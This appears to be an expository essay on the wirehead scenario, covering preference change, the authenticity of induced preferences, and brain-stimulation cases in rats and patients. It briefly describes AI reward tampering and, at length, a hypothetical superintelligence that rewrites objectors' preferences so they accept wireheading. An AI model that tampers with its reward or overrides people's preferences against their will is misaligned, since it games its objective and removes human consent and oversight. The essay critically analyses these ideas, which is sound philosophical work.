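# Wireheading, preference change and which preferences count as a person's own

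## The wirehead scenario and the three questions it raises

Wireheading is stimulating the brain's reward or motivation systems directly, with an electric current, instead of through the activities that normally engage them, such as eating, finishing a piece of work or seeing a friend. In the thought experiment called the wirehead scenario, a powerful system wireheads people and also alters their preferences so that they want to be wireheaded. The scenario resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people simulated experiences but leaves their preferences alone. Altering preferences creates a separate problem, because the usual way to find out whether something suits people is to ask them, and here the system has already determined their answer.

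### Origin and two senses of the word

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would keep pressing a lever to send a current to certain parts of their brains. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven imagined a similar device for humans in his novella "The Organleggers", which appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) retells it, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning, with an implant called a "droud" in his skull that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. People in the story tend to hold "current addicts" responsible for their own condition, since nobody can get a droud without knowing that addiction will follow. The detective suspects that somebody forced the device on his friend and is therefore to blame, so the story is already partly about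 who caused a craving.

People often credit the novella with the word "wirehead" too, perhaps wrongly. One reader who browsed through it for a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, found only "current addiction", and traced "wirehead" to a 1973 Niven story. Another remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but gave no page. Niven used the two terms together in a later novel, describing his hero Louis Wu as "the current addict, the wirehead" in an excerpt that the publisher Macmillan has put online.

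In research on artificial intelligence, the word has a second meaning. A system wireheads when it tampers with its own reward, the signal that measures how well it is doing. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt could tape over the camera. This is a fault in how a machine pursues its task, and it need not involve anyone's brain. Here "wireheading" always has the first meaning, which concerns people.

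### The scenario as denisbider told it

In January 2010 a contributor called denisbider published a short post, "Welcome to Heaven", on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. The post concerns a "friendly" superintelligence, the forum's term for a machine far more capable than any human and built to serve human good. Such a machine is an optimiser, meaning that it chooses actions by how well they score on an objective. Denisbider asked why nearly everyone on the forum assumed that a friendly machine would not wirehead people.

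Denisbider lists three things people find meaningful in life: exploring existing complexity, creating new complexity for themselves and others to explore, and plain pleasure. Denisbider then claims that what people get out of exploring and creating is an enjoyable mental process. A machine that can rewire brains could stimulate that enjoyment directly, like any other pleasure, without the person exploring or creating anything.

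A utilitarian who adds up enjoyment should want the machine to use all available resources to support as many beings as possible, each in permanent and maximal enjoyment. Direct stimulation produces this enjoyment with the fewest resources. If the machine maintains a real or simulated landscape so that somebody can climb a mountain, it uses resources that could have kept more beings in bliss.

Denisbider expects readers to recoil and explains why. People needed to explore and create because those who failed to master their surroundings suffered, and a distaste for idle pleasure was useful under those conditions. Denisbider argues that once the machine masters the surroundings for everyone, the distaste is no longer useful. In this view, anyone who still objects need not feel bad for long, because the machine can modify their preferences until they want an eternally blissful state.

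That last move comes almost as an afterthought. On denisbider's own accounting, an objector's unhappiness lowers the total, so the machine removes it. The modification also leaves nobody who makes the objection, which is easy to mistake for answering it. Much of the later disagreement about the scenario comes from how easily the two are confused.

### Preferences and what can happen to them

A preference is a disposition to rank one option or state of the world above another, which is different from the pleasure that the option brings. A woman waiting for a medical result may prefer to hear the truth even though she knows it will probably make her miserable and a comforting lie would not. Denisbider's opening claim, that people value exploration because they enjoy it, implies that cases like hers are rare or confused.

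Preferences also change over time. A man who has to move for work would rather stay in his old town, but three years later he would not go back even if the firm paid him to. His wish to stay is his prior preference about the move, and his attachment to the new place is his later preference. Nothing sinister has happened to him, but the two preferences lead to opposite judgments of the same move.

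People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who craves a cigarette may wish that she did not crave it. This wish is a meta-preference, or, in the older philosophical term, a second-order desire. If she examines the craving, rejects it and tries to get rid of it, she is acting as a reflective agent, meaning one that can examine its own preferences and endorse, reject or change them.

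An induced preference is one that exists because an outside agent or device produced it. A child who pleads for a particular breakfast cereal after a month of advertisements has one. So does a bored pupil whose teacher gets them to love chess, though few people would think less of the pupil's love of chess for that reason. Every preference has causes, which often include other people, so calling a preference "induced" describes how it arose and leaves open whether anything is wrong with it.

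An authentic preference is one that counts as the person's own under a given theory's test. For example, a medical student from a family of doctors might ask whether he wants to be a doctor himself or has only taken on his father's wish. Theories differ over whether the answer depends mostly on his endorsing the ambition when he thinks it over or on how he acquired it.

### Preference utilitarianism

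Denisbider's sums count enjoyment. An obvious response is to count something else, most naturally what people want. Preference utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, taken together. It rests on an account of welfare called preferentism. According to *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow, 2009), the basic idea of preferentism is that getting what one wants makes one's life go better. A preference is satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A mother's preference that her son abroad be safe is satisfied if he is safe, even if she never gets any news of him.

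The preference view seems to protect people well against wireheading. Most people do not want to be wireheads, so wireheading them would frustrate their preferences however good it felt. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* makes the general point that the preference view captures individual autonomy better than the happiness view does. But it allows that a person may have to act against her own wishes to better satisfy those of others, or potentially those of her future self. If her future wishes can outweigh her present ones, much of the protection depends on who decides what she will wish.

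In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out that one can satisfy a preference either by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and would rather have an apple, one can bring her an apple or get her to prefer bananas. People who call themselves preference utilitarians usually consider only the first option, but the theory as they state it allows both, because it measures only the amount of satisfaction.

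A little notation shows how bad this is. Suppose a person has preferences with strengths *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and let *t* be 1 for each preference that the facts satisfy and 0 for each that they do not. Total satisfaction is then

*S* = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *wₙtₙ*.

An optimiser with *S* as its objective can raise the *t*'s by rearranging the world, but it can also raise the *w*'s or swap one preference for another. Suppose Ann wants the apple with strength 3. Fetching it takes an hour and raises *S* from 0 to 3. Making her want the banana in her hand, with strength 10, takes a minute and raises *S* to 10, so the optimiser does better by changing what she wants than by fetching the apple. Counting the share of preferences satisfied instead of the sum doesn't solve the problem, because deleting every unsatisfied preference brings the share to 100 per cent without changing anything else.

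Zinke describes an extreme version, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every preference the facts do not satisfy and then gives each person a maximally strong preference for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone passionately wants it to be even. Without a further principle, preference utilitarianism implies a duty to plug everybody in. The machine needs no pleasure, unlike denisbider's heaven, so counting preferences instead of enjoyment replaces one form of the scenario with another.

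Meta-preferences might stop the machine, since most people would strongly prefer that no machine rewrite what they want. Zinke replies that the machine need only rewrite preferences in the right order, starting with the highest-order one, here the wish not to be rewritten, and changing the rest once nothing stands in the way. denisbider's machine could use this method on people who object to it.

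The reply seems too quick, though. Zinke defines a preference as satisfied if and only if its content comes true, whether or not the person knows. On Monday, Ann wishes that nobody change her tastes on Tuesday. If the machine removes that wish on Monday night and changes her tastes the next morning, the content of her wish has still not come true. The machine avoids violating her wish only if a wish stops counting once the person no longer has it, and the definition includes no such condition.

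Changing what someone wants is sometimes an acceptable way to satisfy their preferences. Zinke gives the example of a teenage daughter who wants to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't fix. Parents who encourage her interest in painting, or introduce her to punk, do nothing obviously wrong. One could therefore add a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this rule. The reasons for it concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own preferences, and a theory that values only satisfaction doesn't naturally account for them.

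### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about the scenario are often arguing about different questions. The first is whether anybody can modify preferences at will, which would require a change to produce the intended preferences, last, and work even on people who resist it. This is a question of fact, and denisbider stipulates the answer. The second is whether the resulting preferences are the person's own, which depends on what it means to own a preference. The third is whether those preferences should count when somebody judges the change that produced them. This is a question of ethics, or of rational choice if the person judging the change is the one who may undergo it.

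Suppose the answer to the question of fact is yes, and a drug exists that permanently removes all craving for cigarettes. A smoker who hates her habit asks a clinic for the drug and becomes indifferent to cigarettes. Her indifference seems to be her own, because she wanted it and sought it out. Now suppose a man who enjoys smoking and has no wish to stop drinks the same drug, which his wife has slipped into his coffee. He becomes just as indifferent. Whether the indifference is his own is at least open to dispute, and on some theories it becomes his if he endorses it later. But the drug worked equally well in both people, so its success cannot explain why her case is clearer than his.

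The ethical question is also open. Zinke quotes a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which somebody injects you with an addictive drug and promises an ample supply. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and every morning you can satisfy it at once. Once you are addicted, the desire plainly bears on whether you should be given tomorrow's dose, because without it you would be left craving. It is much less clear that the desire bears on whether the first injection benefited you. An induced preference can thus matter to how we should treat a person now and still be poor evidence of whether anyone should have induced it.

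If later preferences did settle that matter, every use of a reliable technique for changing preferences would be justified. Denisbider's machine could make people want endless bliss, but it could as easily make them want to abstain from all pleasure or count blades of grass. In each case they would afterwards approve of the change. Since they would approve whatever the machine made them want, their approval can't show that it made the right change. This holds even when the preference is clearly the person's own. Zinke's would-be pop star may love punk wholeheartedly at thirty, and by most tests that love is hers. But she might have been just as glad if her parents had steered her to painting, so her gladness is weak evidence that they chose the better of the two.

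The opposite mistake is to infer that because preferences can be changed, they have no weight, and the machine may as well change them as change the world. This fails for a similar reason. A surgeon might one day be able to make a person indifferent to pain, but that doesn't make it any better to hurt her this afternoon.

The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a case that isolates the ethical question. A happy person with a fulfilling life can take a pill that, by stipulation, will make them abandon their most important goals, their career and the people they love, and will raise their well-being over their whole life. If only subjective well-being matters, or even only the satisfaction of preferences over a lifetime, the person does better to take it. The post argues that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather keep their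 present attachments. It grants that people are not always right about what is best for them, so refusing the pill does not by itself show that refusal is best. But the person who refuses need not be mistaken about what the pill will do. They may agree that they will be happier and will not miss what they have lost, and count that as part of what is wrong with taking it.

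## What the thought experiment shows

Someone who refuses a pill like that may also be wrong about what it would do. In 2010 the cryptographer Wei Dai asked readers of denisbider's post who had said they didn't want permanent bliss how they knew, when they had never tried it. The exchange that followed helps distinguish what the wirehead scenario can prove from what is merely assumed in it.

### Wei Dai's argument

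Laid out in steps, with "the wire" as shorthand for wireheading, the argument is this:

1. Someone who has never had the wire does not know how it feels.
2. If a preference about an experience rests on a guess about how it feels, then what the person would prefer if they knew is a better guide to what they really want.
3. A friendly AI could work out what a person would prefer if they knew how the wire felt, without putting a wire in their head.
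4. The AI might find that the person would prefer the wire.
5. So a person who does not want the wire may be mistaken.

Wei Dai defends the second step with an example about ice cream. You are choosing between two flavours without knowing how either tastes, and you pick the red one because you like red. An AI then predicts that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Most people would switch without feeling that the AI had tampered with them.

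He had earlier made a similar point about pain. Someone who has never felt much pain might mistakenly agree to a year of torture in return for a year of thinking and doing things. If inexperience can lead people to underrate agony, it can presumably lead them to underrate bliss too.

Wei Dai concludes only that people who don't know how the wire feels perhaps shouldn't be so sure that they prefer to do without it. When another commenter, rwallace, took him to be justifying force, he replied that he had never mentioned forcing anyone.

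### Sotala's reply and the anti-wirehead

Kaj Sotala's *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010) originally answered an argument Wei Dai had not made. Sotala took him to be saying that we might be wrong about what we want now because our wireheaded selves would prefer to be wireheaded. After Wei Dai objected, Sotala added a correction to the post, explaining that Wei Dai had claimed an AI might tell us what we would prefer if we knew how the wire felt. Wei Dai's argument relies on the preferences of a person who has learned how the wire feels, while the one Sotala attacked relies on those of a person whose brain the procedure has already altered.

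The argument from later approval, which Sotala targeted, still deserved an answer, because he had often heard it and had used it himself, and because it follows easily from the view that preferences are what matter. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), Jeff Kaufman finds the idea of forcing the wire on people repellent, and considers whether he should therefore count preferences instead of happiness. He specifies in a footnote that he means current preferences. If future preferences count as well, someone forced to have the wire may come to want to keep it even more strongly than they had wanted to avoid it, and the theory could then justify forcing them.

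Sotala's reply also goes into steps:

1. Separate brain systems support pleasure and wanting, so a wire could give intense pleasure and leave the person wanting more, indifferent to whether it continued, or wanting it to stop.
2. Whether people want the wire afterwards therefore depends on which kind of wire they get.
3. If they do want it afterwards, the procedure has changed their preference by altering their brain.
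4. A changed preference does not show that the earlier one was wrong.
5. So wanting the wire afterwards does not show that it was a mistake not to want it before.

The first step is a claim about the brain, and it needs evidence from patients and animals. But the argument could hold without this step, because even if every wire that gave people pleasure also made them want more, the wire would still have caused that desire.

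Sotala imagines an "anti-wirehead" to convince anyone who still thinks that a person's later approval is enough to justify rewiring them. Somebody rewires a person to be in excruciating pain and to seek to stay that way. If the pain stops, the person compulsively tries to get it back. Nobody would say that the rewiring was all right because the victim has now discovered that they were wrong to want to avoid pain.

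The case refutes the principle that if a procedure leaves people preferring the state it put them in, then it was right to put them in that state. The anti-wirehead does prefer the resulting state, but the procedure was still horrific. Since the principle is supposed to cover every procedure, one counterexample is enough to refute it.

But the anti-wirehead is no problem for someone who counts only enjoyment, as denisbider does. On that view, the anti-wirehead has about the worst life possible and the ordinary wirehead about the best. But if enjoyment is all that counts, nobody has a reason to switch off the current for the sake of a person who enjoys every minute of the wire but wants it to stop. Someone who defends the wire this way also can't reassure objectors by saying they will approve of it later, because their approval made no difference to the verdict.

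Wei Dai's actual argument also holds, as he pointed out in a comment on Sotala's post. In his test, an AI works out whether you would want to become an anti-wirehead if you knew how it felt, and the answer is obviously no. Under this test you would reject the agony but might or might not choose the bliss, whereas asking the altered person gives the same answer for both procedures.

Philosophers of welfare draw a similar distinction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* quotes a case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey about Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final astronaut tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot. According to *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World*, a theory that scores each future by how well Faith's life matches what she wants at the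 time rates the two options equally, other things being equal. The same work quotes a rival view, on which a person's good is what they would desire *now* if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every option. This view is close to Wei Dai's test, and it can favour taking the astronaut tests because it does not count the desires the pill would create in their own right.

An anti-wirehead may not be possible. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) denies that pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience. If a sensation is a pain partly because the person wants it to stop, then somebody who in no way wants it to stop isn't in pain, and the example fails. Sotala could repair it by supposing that the victim hates every moment but is still driven to go back for more. But then the victim's approval looks much weaker, since being driven back to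 a state is a poor sort of endorsement.

Parfit's addict, who gets a daily dose of the drug he craves, shows the same gap between wanting and approving. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* reproduces the original passage, in which Parfit supposes that the addict will always regret having become addicted, even though his desire for the drug each morning is stronger than the regret. A machine that installed only the craving would leave its victims complaining, so Denisbider's machine would also have to change their view of the craving.

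### Sushi, and being wrong about what one wants

Sotala makes a stronger claim than the anti-wirehead needs. He says that every argument that someone is wrong about what they want fails. In his view, a person can be wrong about whether they will *like* something, but if they try it and then want it, the experience has changed them rather than corrected a mistake about what they wanted.

A commenter responded by comparing the wire to sushi. I don't want to try sushi, but a friend talks me into it, and I end up loving it and eating it all the time. The sequence of events is the same with the wire, yet it is natural to say that I was mistaken about sushi and far less natural to say that I was mistaken about the wire. The commenter also described a vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't resist it afterwards, which distresses him terribly. He seems to have been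 right not to want beef, because his objection was never to the taste.

Another commenter explained the difference by what each person expected. The reluctant diner refuses the food because of a mistaken belief that it will taste bad, while the person who refuses the wire correctly expects to enjoy it immensely.

This is a good defence of refusing the wire, but it requires giving up Sotala's general claim, because it allows that a person can be mistaken in not wanting something whenever the preference depends on a prediction that turns out false. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* has an even plainer case, a small child who points at a hot coal and shouts "Want! Want!". The child's preference is strong, and it would be odd to say that burnt fingers had merely replaced it with a different one. In the comments, Sotala accepted that people can be mistaken about their wants in the everyday sense,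 and said that he was using "want" more narrowly.

Even on the narrow use, Sotala's title claims too much. As a commenter reasonably pointed out, a contrary desire on Tuesday doesn't refute a desire I have on Monday, but this doesn't make me infallible about what I desire on Monday. Since a preference is a disposition, I can have false beliefs about it. A man may sincerely think he wants to leave the city yet turn down every chance to go, including ones that meet all his stated conditions. Sotala does establish that a later preference doesn't by itself show that an earlier one was mistaken.

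*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes the ordinary errors more fully. People may be misinformed about consequences, discount how they will feel later, or neglect things they already care about. In each case they give the wrong weight to attitudes they have or will have. But someone who refuses a preference-changing pill does not neglect the attitudes it would have created, because those attitudes never exist.

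That leaves the matter of whether people who refuse the wire really do predict correctly. Wei Dai's rejoinder was that knowing the wire would be the best possible feeling is hardly full knowledge if you don't know how good "best" is. Suppose that a woman values her active life at *A*, expects the wire to give pleasure of intensity *h*, and gives weight *k* to each unit of pleasure. She refuses when

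*A* > *k* × *h*.

With *A* = 100, *k* = 1 and an expected *h* of 60, she refuses. If the true intensity is 1,000, she has made a mistake by her own standards, just like the person who chose the red ice cream. But if she gives no weight to pleasure that comes from a wire, *k* is zero and no information about *h* will change her decision. Sotala uses Wei Dai's own example to compare such a person to someone who wants the best ice cream that isn't blue, and who won't switch on hearing that the blue one tastes better. Paul Crowley, who had argued with Wei Dai under denisbider's post, suggested a third possibility, that the value he himself places on happiness might approach a maximum as the amount of happiness increases. If this maximum is below *A*, he too can refuse without error.

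Sotala also doubted that anyone could add the missing knowledge without adding something else. We can remember having been happy without being happy again. The memory may bring longing, bitterness or nothing, depending on what we associate with it. He thought that if an AI modelled a person who remembered the wire but felt no emotional pull towards it, the person's preferences wouldn't change. A defender of the wire might want to add the pull, but that would mean adding a motive and calling it information.

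This seems too strong, since a fact about intensity can matter to anyone who already weighs pleasure against other things. Sotala came to agree in part. He doubted that such information would sway very many people who decline the wire, but allowed that it might sway some. No one in the exchange had data on how many. Wei Dai's conclusion holds only for people who would accept the wire if the pleasure were intense enough.

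### Eight ways in which wants can change

Both men needed a way to tell learning from tampering. Wei Dai offered a list, mostly taken from a comment by a contributor called Andreas, and proposed a verdict on each item. The brain damage example below is Wei Dai's, and the others are added as illustrations.

| How the want changes | Example | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | A voter works out that two policies she supports contradict each other, and drops one | Acceptable |
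| Updating on new evidence | A tenant learns that the flat he wants is damp | Acceptable |
| Correcting a past computational error | A buyer finds a slip in her sums and no longer wants the bigger car | Acceptable |
| Forgetting information | A man forgets an old insult and wants to see his cousin again | It depends |
| Committing a new computational error | A buyer makes a slip in her sums and now wants a car she can't afford | Unacceptable |
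| Unintentional physical modification | Brain damage leaves a gentle man wanting fights | Unacceptable |
| Intentional physical modification | A smoker takes a drug to end her craving | It depends |
| Other | Someone's taste in music drifts over the years | It depends |

Wei Dai classed his own proposal as updating on evidence, because the AI only works out what a person would want if they were better informed. But the machine in the scenario physically and deliberately modifies an objector's preferences, so that change falls under "it depends".

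The list doesn't specify whose intention counts. The machine intends the change, but for the objector it is much like a head injury. Wei Dai compared Sotala's way of consulting the anti-wirehead to brain damage, even though someone had done the rewiring deliberately. If only the person's own intention counts, then rewriting an objector is unacceptable, but rewriting a volunteer may still be acceptable.

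The best case for leaving the question open comes from people who volunteer to have their preferences changed. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. This isn't enough to motivate him, so he undergoes conditioning until he is motivated. The paper suggests that most people would call his new desire authentic. A commenter on Sotala's post imagined a similar volunteer, Jane Doe, who modifies herself to want exercise but gets the calibration wrong and ends up on the treadmill day and night, never wanting to get off. Jane chose to change and has no complaint afterwards, but her earlier preference makes it plain that the change failed, because she had asked for a liking for exercise and got something else.

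For rwallace, rewiring is acceptable only with informed consent beforehand. This rules out the machine's treatment of objectors, but it also makes it hard to help people whom somebody has already rewired, because an anti-wirehead would refuse a cure. Sotala mentions the anti-wirehead as one of the pitfalls of relying on present consent. It is a serious one, since a rule that protects whatever a person wants now also protects what an attacker made them want. To help the victim, rwallace would need to look back to the consent that the attacker ignored, or treat the victim as unable to consent. He does allow intervention for people with extreme mental disabilities who cannot consent.

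Consent is also a doubtful test when change is gradual. One commenter argued that people would welcome a small improvement to their minds, then another, until they were one step short of total wireheading and could see that the last step was worth taking. He considered refusing at the outset a kind of neurosis. But the person who agrees to the last step has been shaped by all the previous ones. Someone who can see where the series leads may reasonably refuse the first step or set a limit in advance. Another commenter had a related worry about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He wouldn't trust the opinions of the person his ideal self would want to become.

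Evidence and modification are also hard to separate in practice. An afternoon of wireheading would teach a person how it feels and might also leave them craving it. If they asked for more, nobody could easily tell how much of the request came from what they had learned and how much from the effect of the stimulation on their preferences. Wei Dai avoids the problem by assuming an AI that can separate the two without the person trying wireheading.

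### What a stipulated case can establish

Denisbider stipulates that the machine can change preferences, and Sotala asserts that the right technology could make anyone prefer anything. Neither gives evidence for this, and the argument doesn't require any. But the scenario is therefore not evidence that human preferences are so easy to rewrite.

A hypothetical case can still refute a principle meant to hold for every case. Someone might narrow the principle so that later approval justifies any procedure that people can actually carry out, but they would then have to explain why approval starts to justify a procedure once engineers know how to produce that approval. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* answers the objection that such cases are too far from reality by saying that reprogramming artificial minds seems reasonably likely to become possible. The post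 adds that if this kind of manipulation would make someone worse off, our moral views should reflect that whether or not it ever happens.

The scenario does not show that an induced preference has no weight once it exists. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends a version of preferentism, which he calls the desire-satisfaction theory, against objections, including the one that artificially aroused desires are defective. He argues that such desires either are not really defective or are defective in a way the theory can accommodate. The anti-wirehead case doesn't directly refute him, because a theory that gives weight to desires can also give weight to the ones the rewiring frustrated.

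Nor does the scenario make later approval worthless as evidence. Here a little probability helps. Let *G* mean that a change was good for the person and *B* that it was bad. When the person approves afterwards, the odds that the change was good become

odds before hearing of the approval × P(approval | *G*) / P(approval | *B*).

Suppose that nine in ten people whom sushi suits approve of it after trying it, but only one in ten of the others do. The fraction is then 9, and approval is strong evidence that sushi suits someone. The scenario's machine secures approval whatever it does, so both probabilities are 1, the fraction is 1, and approval doesn't change the odds. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a second pill that reverses the first. A man who takes the first pill approves of his new life, but after taking the second he may judge the first a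 mistake, so his verdict depends on which pill he took last.

Real ways of changing people's preferences probably fall somewhere between sushi and the machine. Where a given drug or electrode falls depends on how often the people who receive it come to disapprove of it, and we can't find that out by stipulation.

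## Patients and animals whose wants were changed by stimulation or drugs

Electrodes and drugs have changed what real animals and people want, though never as thoroughly as denisbider's machine does. The earliest evidence comes from Olds and Milner, who ran a current into the septal area of rats' brains at McGill University in 1953. They noticed that the rats kept going back to the part of the apparatus where they had received it. They then connected the current to a lever, and the rats pressed it to receive a short train of pulses each time. Their paper appeared in 1954.

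Later experimenters measured how much rats would give up for the current. Rats with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, pressed a lever for current several thousand times an hour. They crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and tolerated stronger shocks for the current than for food. When experimenters offered food and current together for a limited time each day, some rats took the current and starved. In a 48-hour test, rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed sharply after four to eight hours.

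Electrical brain stimulation can therefore make an animal want something more than it wants food, but the strength of the want depends on where the electrode is and whether the current is still available. Rats stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers current, but quickly start again after receiving a pulse they didn't have to press for.

### Wanting and liking

Olds took the frantic pressing as a sign of pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* recounts how later researchers came to doubt this. To measure pleasure without making the animals work for anything, they ran sugar solution into rats' mouths and watched the rats' faces and bodies. Rats respond to sweetness with rhythmic tongue movements, which researchers treat as a sign of liking.

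Pressing and tongue movements measure different things. According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, when rats' levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's motivation systems, are raised, they run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and are more willing to work for food, but their liking reactions do not reliably change. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this motivational pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire for some goal. The pull normally makes considered desires more urgent, but in addiction it can work against them.

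People aren't always aware of their wants, either. Berridge describes cocaine addicts who, under some conditions, worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. In another experiment, researchers flashed pictures of happy faces at thirsty volunteers, too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers then poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood didn't change. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

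These findings support the first step of Kaj Sotala's argument about the wire, but they also make the rats harder to interpret. A rat starving at a lever may be in bliss, or it may have an urge that brings it little pleasure, and we can't tell which from its pressing. Animals that work to turn a current on will often work to turn it off as well, which would be odd if the current were purely pleasant. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and his colleague Robinson, who describe the brain systems for wanting as "large and robust" and those for liking as "smaller and fragile". If they are right, wireheading people might produce craving much more easily than bliss.

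### Two patients who stimulated themselves

In 1950 Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients, most of them from the back wards of state mental hospitals. His best-known subject is a 24-year-old gay man whom he called B-19. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) write that he had temporal lobe epilepsy and a history of hospital stays for suicidal depression. They report that stimulating his septal region produced pleasure, euphoria, confidence and sexual motivation, and that they then used these responses to start heterosexual behaviour.

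American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder at the time. B-19 was also in a poor position to refuse. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath let him control the current with a button for limited periods. In one three-hour session he pressed it 1,200 times, about once every nine seconds, and he protested whenever Heath's team took it away. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth.

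Heath then showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film and later paid a prostitute to have sex with him while he was receiving stimulation. Heath considered both a success, and said that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on these claims. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into his data.

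Heath's sessions with B-19 don't show a change of orientation, even if Heath reported them accurately. The current itself produced sexual arousal, so B-19's arousal with a woman during or after stimulation doesn't mean that he had come to prefer women. He also depended on Heath for access to the button, which gave him a reason to say what Heath hoped to hear. The case is fair evidence that he wanted the current, but very weak evidence that his sexual preferences changed, let alone permanently.

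*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes another patient, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She had the implant for chronic pain, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), which quotes the case description at length. Nobody was trying to change what she wanted. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations, which she could heighten by running it continuously at 75 per cent of the maximum and adding short bursts at full strength.

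She kept doing this despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. Portenoy and colleagues also found that stimulation weakened the left side of her body, dulled its sensation and impaired her verbal abilities. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years she came to have frequent attacks of anxiety and feelings of unreality, and became almost completely inactive.

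At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. Like Parfit's addict, she wanted something that she also wanted to be without. The stimulation had given her a craving she didn't approve of. Taking the stimulator away didn't remove the craving, at least in the short term, because she remembered what the device could do.

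### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a change that the patient was happy with. Mr. B. had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. When he was about 60, surgeons gave him deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered device under the skin sends pulses to electrodes in the brain. They targeted the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward. Within six months, with therapy added, his score on a standard scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and calm, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

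Music had never mattered much to him, and his taste hadn't changed for decades. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and above all the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else and never tired of it. But whenever the stimulators ran down or switched off by accident, he stopped listening to Cash without noticing and went back to his old favourites.

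This is the best evidence among the human cases that a current can sustain a preference, because it compares the same man with and without the current. But it was not a controlled test. Mr. B.'s mood and obsessive-compulsive symptoms may also have changed when the battery failed, and those changes may have altered his taste. Mantione and colleagues consider a related explanation, that Mr. B. had become confident and Cash's songs suited him. They argue that listening to Cash was not a new compulsion, because he felt no anxiety beforehand and no discomfort when he couldn't listen.

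The patient's return to the Rolling Stones when the current stopped suggests that it overrode his old preference without erasing it. A machine that changed people's preferences this way would have to keep the current on for the change to last.

Nobody chose the patient's new preference for Johnny Cash. His doctors were treating his obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he happened to hear Cash on the radio. Nobody knows whether hearing another singer that day would have had the same effect. To show that stimulation can install a chosen preference, a researcher would have to name the preference in advance, produce it, and show that similar patients did not acquire it without stimulation. Heath named his target in advance, but he had no such comparison.

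### Gambling and other compulsions under dopamine drugs

Mr. B.'s case also can't show how often stimulation changes people's tastes. *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (Christen and Müller, 2017) puts the number of people who had received deep brain stimulation at more than 130,000. Mr. B. may be the only one whose taste in music changed, or there may be many others whose doctors never asked about it.

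Parkinson's disease damages the brain's dopamine system, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute these compulsions mostly to the dopamine drugs.

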